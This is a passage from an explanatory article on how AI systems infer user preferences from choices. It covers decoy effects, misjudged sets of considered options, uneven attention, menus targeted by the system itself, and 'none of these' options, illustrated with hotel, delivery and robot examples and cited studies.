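In that last example, a system could still learn that A is better than B and B is better than C, and be wrong only about how much better. Errors in the ranking and errors in the size of the differences affect different decisions, and a decoy doesn't always cause both.

The decoy in the hotel example multiplied the odds of A against B by 1.67. If 70% of users preferred B without the decoy, adding it would cut B's relative share to 58%. The assistant would underestimate B's lead but still rank B first. If only 60% preferred B, its relative share would fall to 47%, and the assistant would wrongly rank A first. A decoy of this strength reverses the order only if B's true lead is worth less than about $26 to the user, so the user loses at most that much when the assistant picks A instead of B.

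An assistant can book one of the same two hotels again, or decide which to list first, if it knows only the order of the user's preferences. To apply what it has learned to a new choice, it also needs their strength. Suppose it can book a flight that costs $600 more and saves three hours. At $3.52 a minute, the time saved is worth $633, so the assistant buys the ticket. At the true $2.67, it is worth $480, so the user loses $120. This kind of error grows with the size of the decision. An assistant that overestimates a preference is also less likely to check with the user before acting.

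The strength of preferences matters again when a system must balance different people's interests. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users each lose one unit of utility when the chatbot mentions it, and the other 20% each gain ten. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 1.2 units, even though most users would vote against it.

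Choices alone cannot settle such cases, because an even split between the hotels can hide strong and opposite preferences, as with the travelers whose employers do or don't pay. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous comparisons between two options reveal which way people lean overall, but not the source of their disagreement. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that no method can learn people's average utility from such data. Procaccia and colleagues show that this holds even with two people, two options and unlimited comparisons. A survey, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), describes proposals to collect choices among three options instead, which can help separate groups with different tastes. Larger menus may therefore help a model that allows for disagreement, even though they mislead a simple softmax model.

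Another approach is to ask people how strongly they prefer one answer to another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a developer who can either fix a factual error in one answer or improve the style of another. Comparisons between answers to the same question don't show which improvement matters more, and they prove that no method that uses only these comparisons can reliably find the chatbot people would like best. They collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for a better answer. Chatbots trained with these judgments did better on standard tests than chatbots trained only on people's choices between answers.

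Stated prices may also be less sensitive to the menu. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences ...* reports 22 studies of three kinds of context effect, including the attraction effect. All three were weaker when people said what they would pay than when they picked an option. The proposed reason is that naming a price makes people think of what similar things cost elsewhere. This should help only if the options differ in ways that affect market prices, as the size of an apartment does. People have no such prices to recall for goods that nobody sells. Bateman, Munro and Poe (2008), in *Decoy Effects in Choice Experiments and Contingent Valuation*, studied such goods and found that a decoy changed people's choices and also the values they then put on the remaining options.

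## What happens when the system is wrong about which options the user considered?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that people weigh every option on the menu. When a user overlooks an option, a system can draw the wrong conclusion even if there is no context effect and the user chose sensibly from the ones they saw.

Suppose a user picks hotel B after looking only at hotels A and B. The assistant believes that the user is either price-focused or location-focused, with equal probability. It uses the softmax rule with β = 1 and these utilities:

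| Type of user | Hotel A | Hotel B | Hostel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-focused | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Location-focused | 2 | 0 | −1 |

When comparing A with B, a price-focused user picks B 88% of the time and a location-focused user picks it 12% of the time. A pick of B should therefore raise the probability that the user is price-focused from 0.5 to 0.88.

Now suppose the assistant's list also included a cheap, distant hostel. The user never scrolled down to it, but the assistant assumes they did:

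1. A price-focused user who weighed all three options would usually book the hostel. They would pick B with probability exp(2) / (exp(0) + exp(2) + exp(5)), or 4.7%.
2. The hostel would hardly tempt a location-focused user, who would pick B 11.4% of the time instead of 11.9%.
3. The probability that the user is price-focused is then 4.7 / (4.7 + 11.4), or 0.29.

The assistant concludes that the user probably cares more about location, even though the user picked the cheaper of the only two hotels they saw. Repeated choices make the error worse. If the user books B on five trips without noticing the hostel, the assistant's probability that they are price-focused falls to about 1%.

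Neither explanation fits the picks, which is a warning sign. Even a location-focused user who saw all three options would have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of picking B five times in a row. The assistant would also do better if it were less sure of its assumption. If it allowed a 10% chance that the user had missed the hostel, whichever type they were, it would still favor the correct user type after one pick, giving it a probability of 0.53.

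### Clicks, instructions and off switches

The same problem arises when nobody shows the user a menu. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of behavior as choices from a set, in a framework they call reward-rational implicit choice. To interpret a person's behavior, a system needs the set of things the person could have done and a "grounding function", which links each option to the outcomes it stands for. The system then applies the softmax rule, using the average reward of an option's outcomes as the option's utility. Clicking on hotel B stands for one outcome, a stay there, but clicking on "Summary" stands for many possible summaries, so the system averages their rewards.

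When someone switches off a robot, the set of options contains switching it off and doing nothing. If the person switches it off, the robot stays where it is, and if they do nothing, it finishes what it had started. The robot can therefore infer that the person expected its plan to turn out worse than staying still.

Instructions work in a similar way. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by not moving at all. But someone who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so, so the instruction suggests that they want it to go somewhere by a dry route. This inference is only as reliable as the robot's guess about what else the person might have said.

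Researchers still use the framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models demonstrations, comparisons and use of the off switch as choices of this kind.

### Five kinds of mismatch

Freedman and colleagues studied what happens within this framework when the assumed set differs from the considered set. They call this mismatch choice set misspecification, a term economists already used. In *The effect of choice set misspecification on welfare measures*, Li, Adamowicz and Swait (2015) examined how it biases estimates of how much people value environmental changes.

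Freedman and colleagues leave out cases where the person picks something outside the assumed set. A system can detect those cases immediately, as when a user ignores the listed options and types "jquery", and should then fall back on a safe default. The researchers sort the remaining cases into five classes, each labeled with a letter and a number.

The letter shows whether the user considered the option that is best for them across both sets. In class A they did, and in class B they missed it but the system assumes they saw it. The number describes the assumed set: 1 means that it lacks options the user considered, 2 means that it contains extra ones, and 3 means both. There is no class B1, because an assumed set with no extra options can't contain one that the user missed.

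The hotel example can illustrate all five if the user sometimes also has a friend's spare room in mind:

| Class | User considered | System assumes | Best for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A, B, spare room | A, B | B |
| A2 | A, B | A, B, hostel | B |
| A3 | A, B, spare room | A, B, hostel | B |
| B2 | A, B | A, B, hostel | Hostel |
| B3 | A, B, spare room | A, B, hostel | Hostel |

If an assistant assumes the user considered exactly the options it listed, it will be in class A2 or B2 whenever the user skips part of the list and has nothing else in mind. The opening example is in class B2 if the user is focused on price. Classes A1, A3 and B3 occur only when the user considered an option the assistant didn't list.

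### Routes across a field of lava

Freedman and colleagues tested the five classes in simulations. A robot had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right within 35 steps. Some squares contained lava, in varying amounts. The robot was given the reward for reaching the goal, 2 points, but it had to infer how good or bad it was to touch lava or take another step from a route that a simulated person demonstrated.

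For each of four grids, the researchers collected all the routes that would be ideal under at least one possible set of preferences. They drew random pairs of subsets from this collection, six pairs per grid for each class. In each pair, one subset was the routes the person considered, and the other was the routes the robot assumed the person considered. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route in their own subset.

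The robot interpreted this route twice, once using the considered set and once using the assumed set. Freedman and colleagues measured the change in entropy, or how spread out the robot's beliefs are, to see whether the assumed set made the robot too confident or not confident enough. They also measured regret, the number of points the robot lost by planning its own route from the beliefs it formed with the assumed set instead of those it formed with the considered set.

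| Class | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too confident | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Not confident enough | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Too confident | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Not confident enough | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | No clear pattern | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so assuming the wrong set of options often didn't affect how well the robot did. The average losses were tiny as long as the person had considered the best route. In class B2, the average loss was about a ninth of the value of reaching the goal, and in class B3 it was slightly more than the full value.

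The figure for B3 depends heavily on a few very bad runs. Each class has 24 runs, and the worst one in B3 lost 24.7 points, half of the total. Without it, the mean would be about 1.1, still almost five times the figure for B2.

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random subsets are not a realistic model of what people overlook, so they also tested a more natural bias on a fifth grid. Many people take a "goal" to be where a task ends, so the simulated person considered only routes that ended there. The robot treated the goal as one source of points among others and assumed the person had also considered one more route, which avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal.

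The person therefore demonstrated a long route through some lava, and the robot inferred that they had rejected the lava-free route. The regret was 0.666, about three times the average for class B2, even though the two sets differed by only one route. An assistant could make a similar mistake if it assumed that everyone who books a hotel has considered joining the meeting by video.

### How a system can learn the opposite of the truth

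In the worst runs of class B3, the robot concluded that the person wanted what they were trying to avoid. One simulated person had only two routes to choose from, both long and full of lava, and demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the person could also have chosen shorter routes that touched less lava. Since the person seemed to have passed over these, the robot inferred that they liked both lava and long journeys.

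When the person's pick is the worst option in the assumed set, the softmax rule makes it the least likely choice under their true preferences and more likely under opposite ones. Only B3 of the five classes allows the pick to be the worst option. In the A classes, the pick is the best option in the assumed set. In B2, the assumed set includes everything the person considered, so if they considered more than one option, it contains at least one worse than their pick.

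With the same two poor routes and an assumed set from class B2, the robot correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, because the assumed set included the route with more lava that they had turned down. But the set also included shorter routes with the same amount of lava as the one they picked, so the robot still wrongly concluded that they liked to take their time.

A hotel assistant could make the same error. Suppose it lists hotel A ($220, 5 minutes away) and hotel D ($240, 10 minutes), but the user notices only D. The user compares it with a hotel from another website that costs $300 and is 20 minutes away, and sensibly picks D. If each step up in price and distance costs this user one unit of utility, and the assistant starts out undecided between these preferences and their exact opposite, then:

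- With the right set, D and the $300 hotel, the probability of the true preferences rises to 73%.
- With the assumed set, A and D, it falls to 27%.

A sensible assistant would assume from the start that nobody enjoys paying more for a longer journey. It would then need another explanation for the choice, perhaps that the user chooses carelessly or likes D's brand. In Freedman and colleagues' shopping example, a robot that watched someone buy expensive peanuts concluded that the shopper liked flashy packaging.

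### When opposite mistakes cancel out

The wrong set can improve the robot's results, as it did on average in class A2, because a false assumption can push the robot's beliefs toward the truth by luck. Regret can reflect this improvement because it compares the robot with how it would have done using the right set, not with a robot that knows the person's preferences.

For example, suppose a price-focused user picks B after seeing only A and B. The assistant should then infer a probability of 0.88 that the user is price-focused. If the assistant wrongly assumes that the user also turned down a hotel next door to the meeting, with a utility of 3 for location-focused users and −1 for price-focused ones, the probability rises to 0.96. If the assistant instead wrongly assumes that the user turned down another budget hotel, with a utility of 1.5 for price-focused users and −1 for location-focused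 ones, the probability falls to 0.83. B is this user's best option in all three sets.

Freedman and colleagues prove that such gains and losses cancel out under certain conditions. Suppose the user would pick the same option from two sets, X and Y. Let R(X) be the reward the system earns for the user after interpreting the pick as a choice from X, and define R(Y) in the same way.

If the user considered X and the system assumes Y, the regret is R(X) − R(Y). If the user considered Y and the system assumes X, the user still picks the same option, so the regret is R(Y) − R(X). The two regrets add up to zero. If the two situations are equally likely, and the same holds for every other pair of sets, the expected regret is zero.

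This explains why the results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, since swapping the two sets turns any A1 case into an A2 case. It also fits the tiny average regret in class A3, where swapping the sets produces another A3 case.

An assistant can't rely on this theorem, because both of its conditions are likely to fail. The first is that the system is as likely to mistake set X for set Y as to mistake Y for X. An assistant that always assumes users considered exactly the options it listed will err more often in one direction, since users overlook listed hotels more easily than they consider unlisted ones. The second is that the user would pick the same option from either set, which excludes every case where they missed something better. Even when both conditions hold, one user's losses are offset only by another user's gains.

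### Is it safer to assume too many options or too few?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that systems should lean toward assuming the user considered a large set of options. Adding options to the assumed set makes class B3 errors less likely, and these were by far the most harmful in their experiments. It also makes class A2 errors more likely, but these were slightly helpful.

The average gain of 0.04 in A2 could easily be chance, given a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 runs. The case for assuming a large set therefore depends mainly on avoiding B3. A larger set can do that by including whatever else the user weighed, but this turns B3 into B2, which was also harmful on average.

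Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They study people who steer a robot arm with a joystick to teach it a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee. An inexperienced user may spill some coffee every time because they can't keep the cup upright. If the robot assumes that this user could have demonstrated any movement, including a steady one, it concludes that they wanted to spill.

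Their proofs assume that the person always picks the best available option, and that the robot infers preferences on that basis. The robot can then completely rule out some preferences from a single choice, and it can rule out more when it assumes the person considered a larger set of options.

If a user who never errs picks B over A, a minute is worth at most $2.67 to them. Suppose the assistant wrongly assumes that they also considered a hostel that costs $100 and is 65 minutes away. B costs $40 more than the hostel and saves 30 minutes, so the assistant also infers that a minute is worth at least $1.33 to them. If the user actually values a minute at $1, the assistant has ruled out the correct value.

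If the assistant makes the opposite mistake and assumes that the user considered only B, it learns nothing, because B is the best option in that set whatever the user wants. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in general, a system that overestimates the set can become certain of the wrong preferences, while one that underestimates it can at worst learn nothing.

The two papers disagree less than their advice suggests. In Jonnavittula and Losey's worst case, the assumed set contains a better option that the user couldn't choose. This is Freedman and colleagues' class B2, where they also found harm. In class A2, the user picked the best option in both the actual and assumed sets, so under Jonnavittula and Losey's assumptions, a larger assumed set would rule out more wrong answers but never the right one.

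The papers also consider different mistakes. Jonnavittula and Losey compare assumed sets that only add options with sets that only leave some out, so they don't cover class B3, where the assumed set has extra options and also lacks some that the user considered. They also study the worst case, while Freedman and colleagues base their advice mostly on averages.

Jonnavittula and Losey find that overestimating the set of options a person considered makes a robot too confident, whereas Freedman and colleagues' robots were usually not confident enough in that situation. Part of the disagreement comes from the assumption that people never err, under which an extra option can only rule preferences out and so can only make the system more certain. Under the softmax rule, an extra option can move the system's confidence either way, as the budget hotel and the hotel next door did. The guarantee for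 small sets also fails when people can err. If a location-focused user considers all three options in the opening example but picks B by mistake, an assistant that leaves out the hostel becomes 88% sure that the user is price-focused.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Jonnavittula and Losey found the same pattern in simulations where people did make mistakes. In those simulations, the overestimating robot assumed that the person could have demonstrated anything, while the underestimating ones compared each demonstration with slightly altered versions of it. Freedman and colleagues drew both sets at random from routes that were each ideal for someone. Neither team varied these details separately, so it isn't clear which of them matters.

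Jonnavittula and Losey also tested their approach on 10 students, who gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. Their robot assumed that people could have produced only movements similar to or simpler than the ones they demonstrated, such as movements with small slips or fewer joystick commands. It inferred the students' goals more accurately than a robot that assumed they could have made any movement. But the researchers had deliberately made all three tasks too hard to demonstrate properly, which is when overestimating people's abilities does the most damage. The study doesn't show how well the method would work with skilled users.

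No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either set of experiments or compared the two recommendations on menus. The closest later work from Losey's group is *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025), in which a robot considers actions close to the ones it saw and looks for a simple rule the person might have meant to show. The designer sets how far these actions may be from the demonstrated ones, with a shorter distance for experts. The method learned better than existing ones from 20 people's demonstrations, but Sagheb and Losey did not vary the assumed set of options.

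### Leaving options out of the formula

Results from economics give some support to assuming that people considered a smaller set of options. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, simulated 1,000 people who each considered 10 of 100 options. A softmax model that assumed they had considered all 100 overestimated the weight of one feature relative to another by 32% on average. When the model used the true sets, the average error was less than 1%. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, found the same kind of bias in estimates from real purchases of breakfast cereal.

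Leaving out options that people did consider can be harmless if the softmax rule is right. Because of IIA, a system can still learn about two hotels after dropping a third. Guevara explains the condition for this, which goes back to the economist Daniel McFadden's 1978 work. Suppose someone considers 10 hotels, and the system keeps the one they picked plus two of the other nine, chosen at random. Whichever hotel they picked, the chance of keeping any particular pair of the others is 1 in 36. Knowing which three hotels were kept therefore gives no hint about which one the person picked, so the system can use the ordinary formula.

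If the reduced set contains such a hint, the system has to correct for it. Suppose an assistant isn't sure whether users scroll down to hotel C, so it adds C to the assumed set only when they pick it. C is then chosen every time it appears in the set, so the assistant will greatly overestimate how much people like it. The guarantee doesn't cover Jonnavittula and Losey's method either, because their robot builds the other options from the demonstration.

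A user's picks can take a long time to reveal which options they considered, because people rarely pick the options they like least. Jonnavittula and Losey consider someone who can either tilt a mug or flip it over, and strongly prefers to tilt it. They calculate that, with β = 5 and rewards of 1 for tilting and 0 for flipping, there is at most a 29% chance that this person will flip the mug even once in 50 demonstrations.

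Which options an assistant should assume the user considered probably depends on the menu. If the menu is a long list of hotels, the user has probably skipped some, so it makes sense to leave out any that never appeared on the screen. If it is a question with two short options, the user has probably read both, and the greater risk is that they had in mind an option that wasn't offered. Assuming a larger set would then help only if the assistant could guess what that option was.

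### Options that people saw but barely weighed

So far an option has been either in the considered set or not, but people often notice an option without examining it closely. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that this can mislead a system even when people see just two options at a time and notice both. In this model, the log-odds of picking one option over another are

log-odds = default + attention × (difference in reward)

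The default covers habits and first impressions, such as preferring whichever answer comes first. The difference in reward is how much better one option would seem after careful thought. Attention varies between pairs, depending on how easy the difference is to see.

An even split between two answers could therefore mean that they are equally good, or that one contains a serious mistake that few people notice. The softmax rule treats both cases as a tie. The second case matters more when people judge an AI system's work, because they can easily approve a polished answer with a hidden flaw.

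Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, option A is better than B, which is better than C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see than the others. At one level of attention, people make these choices:

| Pair | Share who pick the better option |
|---|---|
| A or B | 60% |
| A or C | 60% |
| B or C | 88% |

The majority picks the better option in every pair. But when the three pairs come up equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average chance of winning, which is 60% for A and 64% for B, so it ranks B first. If every pair had received equal attention, A would have ranked first.

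More picks of the same kind cannot fix this, because Xing proves that for any set of preferences, some combination of attention and defaults makes those preferences fit the data perfectly. Even if the system knows how attentive people were and there are no defaults, it needs more picks when people are less attentive. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of picks the system needs to tell which of two options is better.

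Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score per model could explain the votes, then for any three models A, B and C, the log-odds of A against B, B against C and C against A would add up to zero, apart from chance variation. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds did not fit this pattern, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average (p = .008).

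The estimated excess was largest for coding questions, where answers may take more effort to judge. But the votes came from many people and many questions, and mixing different tastes can produce the same pattern, so Xing doesn't claim that inattention caused the excess.

People's choices alone don't show whether they didn't care about something or didn't examine it, but a system can ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies this idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. It models people as attending more to some features of a task than to others, so a robot learns little about a feature that the demonstrations treat inconsistently. The robot then asks the person to explain the features it is unsure about. A hotel assistant could similarly ask "Did you see the hostel for $100?" before concluding that the user turned it down.

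## What if the menu reflects the system's guesses or leaves out what the user wants?

An assistant often builds the menu from its guess about what the user will like, whereas the examples so far have mostly compared menus as if they were assigned at random. If the assistant shows nearby hotels to people who seem to be in a hurry, those people differ from everyone else before they pick anything. Choice set confounding is the bias that arises when the options a system offers people depend on their preferences.

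Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a food-delivery platform that lists two restaurants, Aki (sushi) and Bella Napoli (pizza). Half the users prefer Aki and half prefer Bella Napoli. A third restaurant, Chiyo, then joins. It sells expensive sushi that nobody orders online. The platform's algorithm adds Chiyo to the lists of users who seem to like sushi, so 90% of the sushi lovers see it, along with 10% of the pizza lovers. Out of 1,000 users:

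| List | Sushi lovers who see it | Pizza lovers who see it | Aki's share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aki and Bella Napoli | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Aki, Bella Napoli and Chiyo | 450 | 50 | 90% |

These users would all have ordered the same meal from either list, but Chiyo looks like a very powerful decoy because Aki's share is nine times as high when Chiyo is on the list.

If the same mix of people with fixed preferences sees both menus, their picks cannot violate regularity. But Wang proves that when a system can target its menus, choosing which one to show each person, people with fixed preferences could have produced any pattern of picks. In the proof, each pick comes from someone who ranks the chosen option above everything else, and the system happened to show that person that menu. So picks from targeted menus can never prove a context effect by themselves.

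### Correcting for who saw which menu

Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) adapted two corrections from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Both use the system's data about each user.

The first correction weights each pick by one divided by the probability that a user of that kind would see that menu. Suppose the platform can tell from past orders exactly who likes sushi. On the longer list, each sushi lover gets a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each pizza lover 1/0.1, or 10. The 450 sushi lovers then count as 500 people, and so do the 50 pizza lovers. Aki's weighted share is 50% on both the longer and shorter lists, so the decoy effect disappears.

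This works only if the system knows the menu probabilities or can estimate them well. Among users who look the same to the system, the menu must also be unrelated to their preferences. And every kind of user needs some chance of seeing every menu. The last condition fails easily. Suppose the platform adds Chiyo for all users whose order history is mostly sushi, and for no one else, and that the history is misleading for 10% of each group. The table would look the same, but no user with a pizza history would ever have seen the longer list, so there would be no picks from that list by those users to weight.

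Even when the condition holds, rare combinations make the result noisy. Each of the 50 pizza lovers who saw the longer list counts as ten people, so a few unusual orders among them would change the result a lot.

The second correction adds the user's characteristics to the choice formula, so that Aki's utility varies with the user's order history. The model then compares sushi lovers who saw Chiyo with sushi lovers who didn't, and does the same for pizza lovers. Chiyo makes no difference in either group. This method doesn't need the menu probabilities, but the characteristics have to capture the relevant differences in taste, and the formula that links them to utility has to be right. It can also give an answer for menus that a group never saw, but that answer comes from the formula rather than from observed picks.

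When Tomlinson and colleagues applied their corrections to real data, including hotel bookings and commuters' choices of transport, people's choices looked more consistent with stable preferences. Some of the apparent context effects therefore seem to have come from differences in who saw which options. The same could be true of the wine purchases.

A system that chose the menus itself can more easily correct for their effect on users' choices. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a recommender has access to all the information behind its past recommendations, so in principle it can adjust for all of it. This is probably harder for an assistant that writes its options after a long conversation, because the relevant information is the whole conversation. The assistant may also never write the same menu twice, which makes it hard to estimate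 how likely a given menu was.

### What the picks show without any user data

Wang's own method needs no information about users, only how often each menu appeared and what people picked from it. In the delivery example, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Of the 1,000 users, 450 picked Aki from the longer list. They prefer Aki to both other restaurants, so they would pick it from either list.
2. Another 50 picked Aki from the shorter list. They prefer Aki to Bella Napoli, but might have picked Chiyo if they had seen it.
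3. The other 500 picked Bella Napoli, so they prefer it to Aki.

If everyone saw the shorter list, exactly 50% would pick Aki, compared with between 45% and 50% if everyone saw the longer one. These figures are far more accurate than the raw shares of 10% and 90%.

The ranges are narrow partly because nobody picked Chiyo. Someone who picks Chiyo from the longer list reveals nothing about how they would choose between Aki and Bella Napoli, so each such pick would widen the range for that comparison.

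The method also assumes that everyone has a fixed ranking and picks the highest-ranked option on the list. The calculation therefore shows what people would choose without context effects, but it cannot test whether those effects exist.

Wang also shows how to get exact answers instead of ranges, using data from several markets where people have different tastes. This requires that the system target its menus the same way in every market, and that the targeting depend on a user's preferences only through the option the user would pick from that menu. Wang notes that a company that runs different experiments in different places would break the first condition.

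### Menus that confirm a guess

Confounding gets worse when a system uses a user's picks to choose the options for the next menu. Suppose an assistant suspects that a user cares mainly about location, so for each trip it offers only hotel A ($220, 5 minutes from the meeting) and hotel S ($212, 8 minutes). The user values saving a minute of travel at only $1 and would usually book hotel B ($140, 35 minutes) if the assistant listed it. Over five trips, the user picks S three times and A twice.

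What the assistant learns depends on which options it assumes the user could have chosen. As before, it starts with equal probabilities that a minute is worth $1 or $4, and each $50 of advantage multiplies the odds by e.

| Assumed set | Probability of $4 a minute after five trips |
|---|---|
| A and S, the hotels it offered | 48% |
| A, S and B, as if the user could have booked any of them | 95% |

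If the assistant uses the wrong set of options, it treats every booking as a decision to turn down B. It becomes almost certain of its original guess, although it never gave the user a chance to contradict it. This resembles the earlier mistake about a hostel that the user never noticed, except that here the assistant itself removed the cheap hotel. An assistant that only kept a note such as "booked a hotel within 10 minutes, five times out of five" would make the same mistake.

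With the right set, the assistant avoids drawing a false conclusion, but it learns almost nothing about the value of time because A and S are so similar. If it keeps offering close hotels because that was its first guess, it could stay wrong for a long time.

In *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024) measured how much this kind of record keeping matters when real people make the choices. Each participant made 40 choices from menus of four educational courses. The researchers showed five of the courses about three times as often as the others. Most standard recommendation methods, which learn from picks without using the rest of the menu, overrated these five courses by up to 17 places in a ranking of 50. Models that used the full menu behind each pick, including the softmax model, showed almost no bias.

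Courses also ranked 8 to 10 places differently depending on whether the researchers had paired them with popular or unpopular ones, and again the models that used the full menu were almost unaffected. Krause and colleagues chose the amount of overexposure arbitrarily, so the size of these errors doesn't carry over to real platforms. They also didn't target the menus at people's tastes, so their experiment shows that recording the menu fixes errors about what people could have picked, but not that this is enough when the menus depend on preferences.

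Other researchers have simulated what happens when a recommender learns from its own recommendations over many rounds. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), users' behavior became more alike with each round, and users got less of what they wanted, some losing more than others. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) tested a correction that made users' experiences more varied when the feedback loop had made them alike. But the loop is not always the cause. In one setting, a recommender that learned from randomly chosen items made users more alike than one that learned from its own recommendations.

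People's interests may also change in response to what they see. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) analyzes a mathematical model of this process, in which interests can drift to extremes. A perfectly accurate recommender often sped up this drift. The best remedies in the paper were to keep showing some items at random and to keep adding new ones to the pool.

### When none of the options fits

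A choice can also be misleading when the option the user wants isn't on the menu. If the user has to pick something anyway, the pick shows only which offered option they dislike least. Under the softmax rule, this can look the same as a choice between options they like, because adding the same number to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, a choice between two excellent hotels with utilities of 6 and 5 has the same probabilities as a choice between two terrible ones with utilities of −5 and −6.

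This matters in surveys of real decisions. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, asked 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes to choose between lifestyle programs. Each patient answered nine questions that let them decline both programs and nine that didn't, and 21.4% always opted out when they could. If the survey had included only the forced questions, about a fifth of its data on which programs people prefer would have come from people who might not have joined any of them. (Some may have opted out just to finish sooner.)

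*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes OR-Clarify, a test that measures how often a similar problem arises when an AI agent writes the options. The agent helps a business plan something, such as delivery routes, from a description that leaves out important requirements. For example, the description may not include whether couriers have to return to where they started. The agent asks questions until it decides it has enough information, and a language model plays the user. The test's 100 cases have 178 missing requirements in total.

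In one version, the agent offers three options with each question, and the simulated user must pick the closest one even if none is right. The other version adds a fourth option, D, which lets the user type a short correction. The researchers ran each version five times per case, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent.

| Result | Three options | Three options plus free text |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that recovered every core requirement | 44.7% | 50.6% |
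| Runs that recovered every requirement | 41.4% | 47.4% |
| Unconfirmed assumptions per run | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Questions per run | 2.40 | 2.35 |

In the version with free text, none of the agent's three options fitted in 132 of 1,129 audited choice events (about 12%). The simulated user typed a correction every time. Without the free-text option, D, it would have had to give a wrong or misleading answer in cases like these.

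Ge and colleagues warn that these event rates don't estimate the causal effect of option D, because the two versions of the agent can ask different questions. For example, an agent that reads a typed correction may then ask a question it would not otherwise have asked. The comparison may also miss some of the harm that forced answers do, because the scoring counts a requirement as recovered if the agent asked about it or explicitly checked its assumption. An agent could ask the right question, get a forced wrong answer and still receive credit.

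Simulated users are also more diligent than people. This one compared the options with the facts each time and typed a correction whenever none fit. A busy person might click the closest option instead, which would make free text less useful than it was here.

Free text also doesn't help with questions the agent never asks. With the same model and the same option D, a method that kept a list of unresolved points recovered every core requirement in 67.5% of runs, a much larger improvement than free text brought. But it asked about 10 questions per run instead of 2.35, which real users might not tolerate.

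Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025), in *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, had 50 people play clients describing a design project. Some typed their answers and others chose from a list. Those who chose from a list gave clearer answers, but rated the system as less dependable. If a client wants something that isn't on the list and clicks the nearest option, the system records a clear answer that doesn't match what the client wants.

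### Learning from "none of these"

Economists call a way to pick none of the offered options an outside option. A system can treat it as a safety valve and ignore it otherwise, or it can learn from it. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, do the second with a reward model for a chatbot. Their annotators see several answers and can reject them all. The score of "none" is fixed at zero, and since exp(0) is 1, the softmax rule becomes

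P(i | S) = exp(R(i)) / (1 + [the sum of exp(R(j)) over every answer j in S])

P(none | S) = 1 / (1 + [the same sum])

Here R(i) is the score of answer i. Dividing the first line by the second gives R(i) = ln(P(i | S) / P(none | S)), so an answer's score is the logarithm of the odds that people choose it over "none". If the only alternative were to reject the answer, people would usually accept one with a positive score and reject one with a negative score.

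Comparisons alone can't provide this zero point. Suppose annotators judge two answers to each of two questions, with these invented results:

| Question | Pick answer A | Pick answer B | Pick neither | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| Second | 20% | 10% | 70% | −1.25 | −1.95 |

In both cases people prefer A to B by two to one, and A's score is 0.69 higher than B's. A model given only the picks between A and B would treat the two questions alike, even though A is a good answer to the first and a bad answer to the second.

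Developers sometimes collect this information and throw it away. Rho and Lee mention a public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators could mark both answers as invalid. Its creators removed those examples before training.

Rho and Lee tested their model on a chatbot's tendency to return the best of many drafts even when all of them are bad. They trained a very small language model, Gemma 3 270M, to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, then gave it the openings of negative reviews. A program that detects positive and negative language scored the drafts in place of human annotators, and the researchers added random noise to imitate a person choosing between two drafts and "neither".

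When the system chose the best of 32 drafts, it accepted 210 bad ones, compared with 104 when it wrote only one draft each time. More drafts give the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. Rho and Lee then raised the score a draft needed to pass, and checked after every 16 drafts whether one had passed. This cut the number of bad drafts accepted by 70%, to 63, but the system also accepted only 65.7% of good drafts, down from 95.4%.

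Both systems used the reward model with the outside option, so the fall from 210 to 63 shows the effect of a stricter cutoff, not how much better this model is than one trained only on comparisons. The outside option gives the cutoff a meaning, but nobody has yet shown in this setting how well it works with real annotators.

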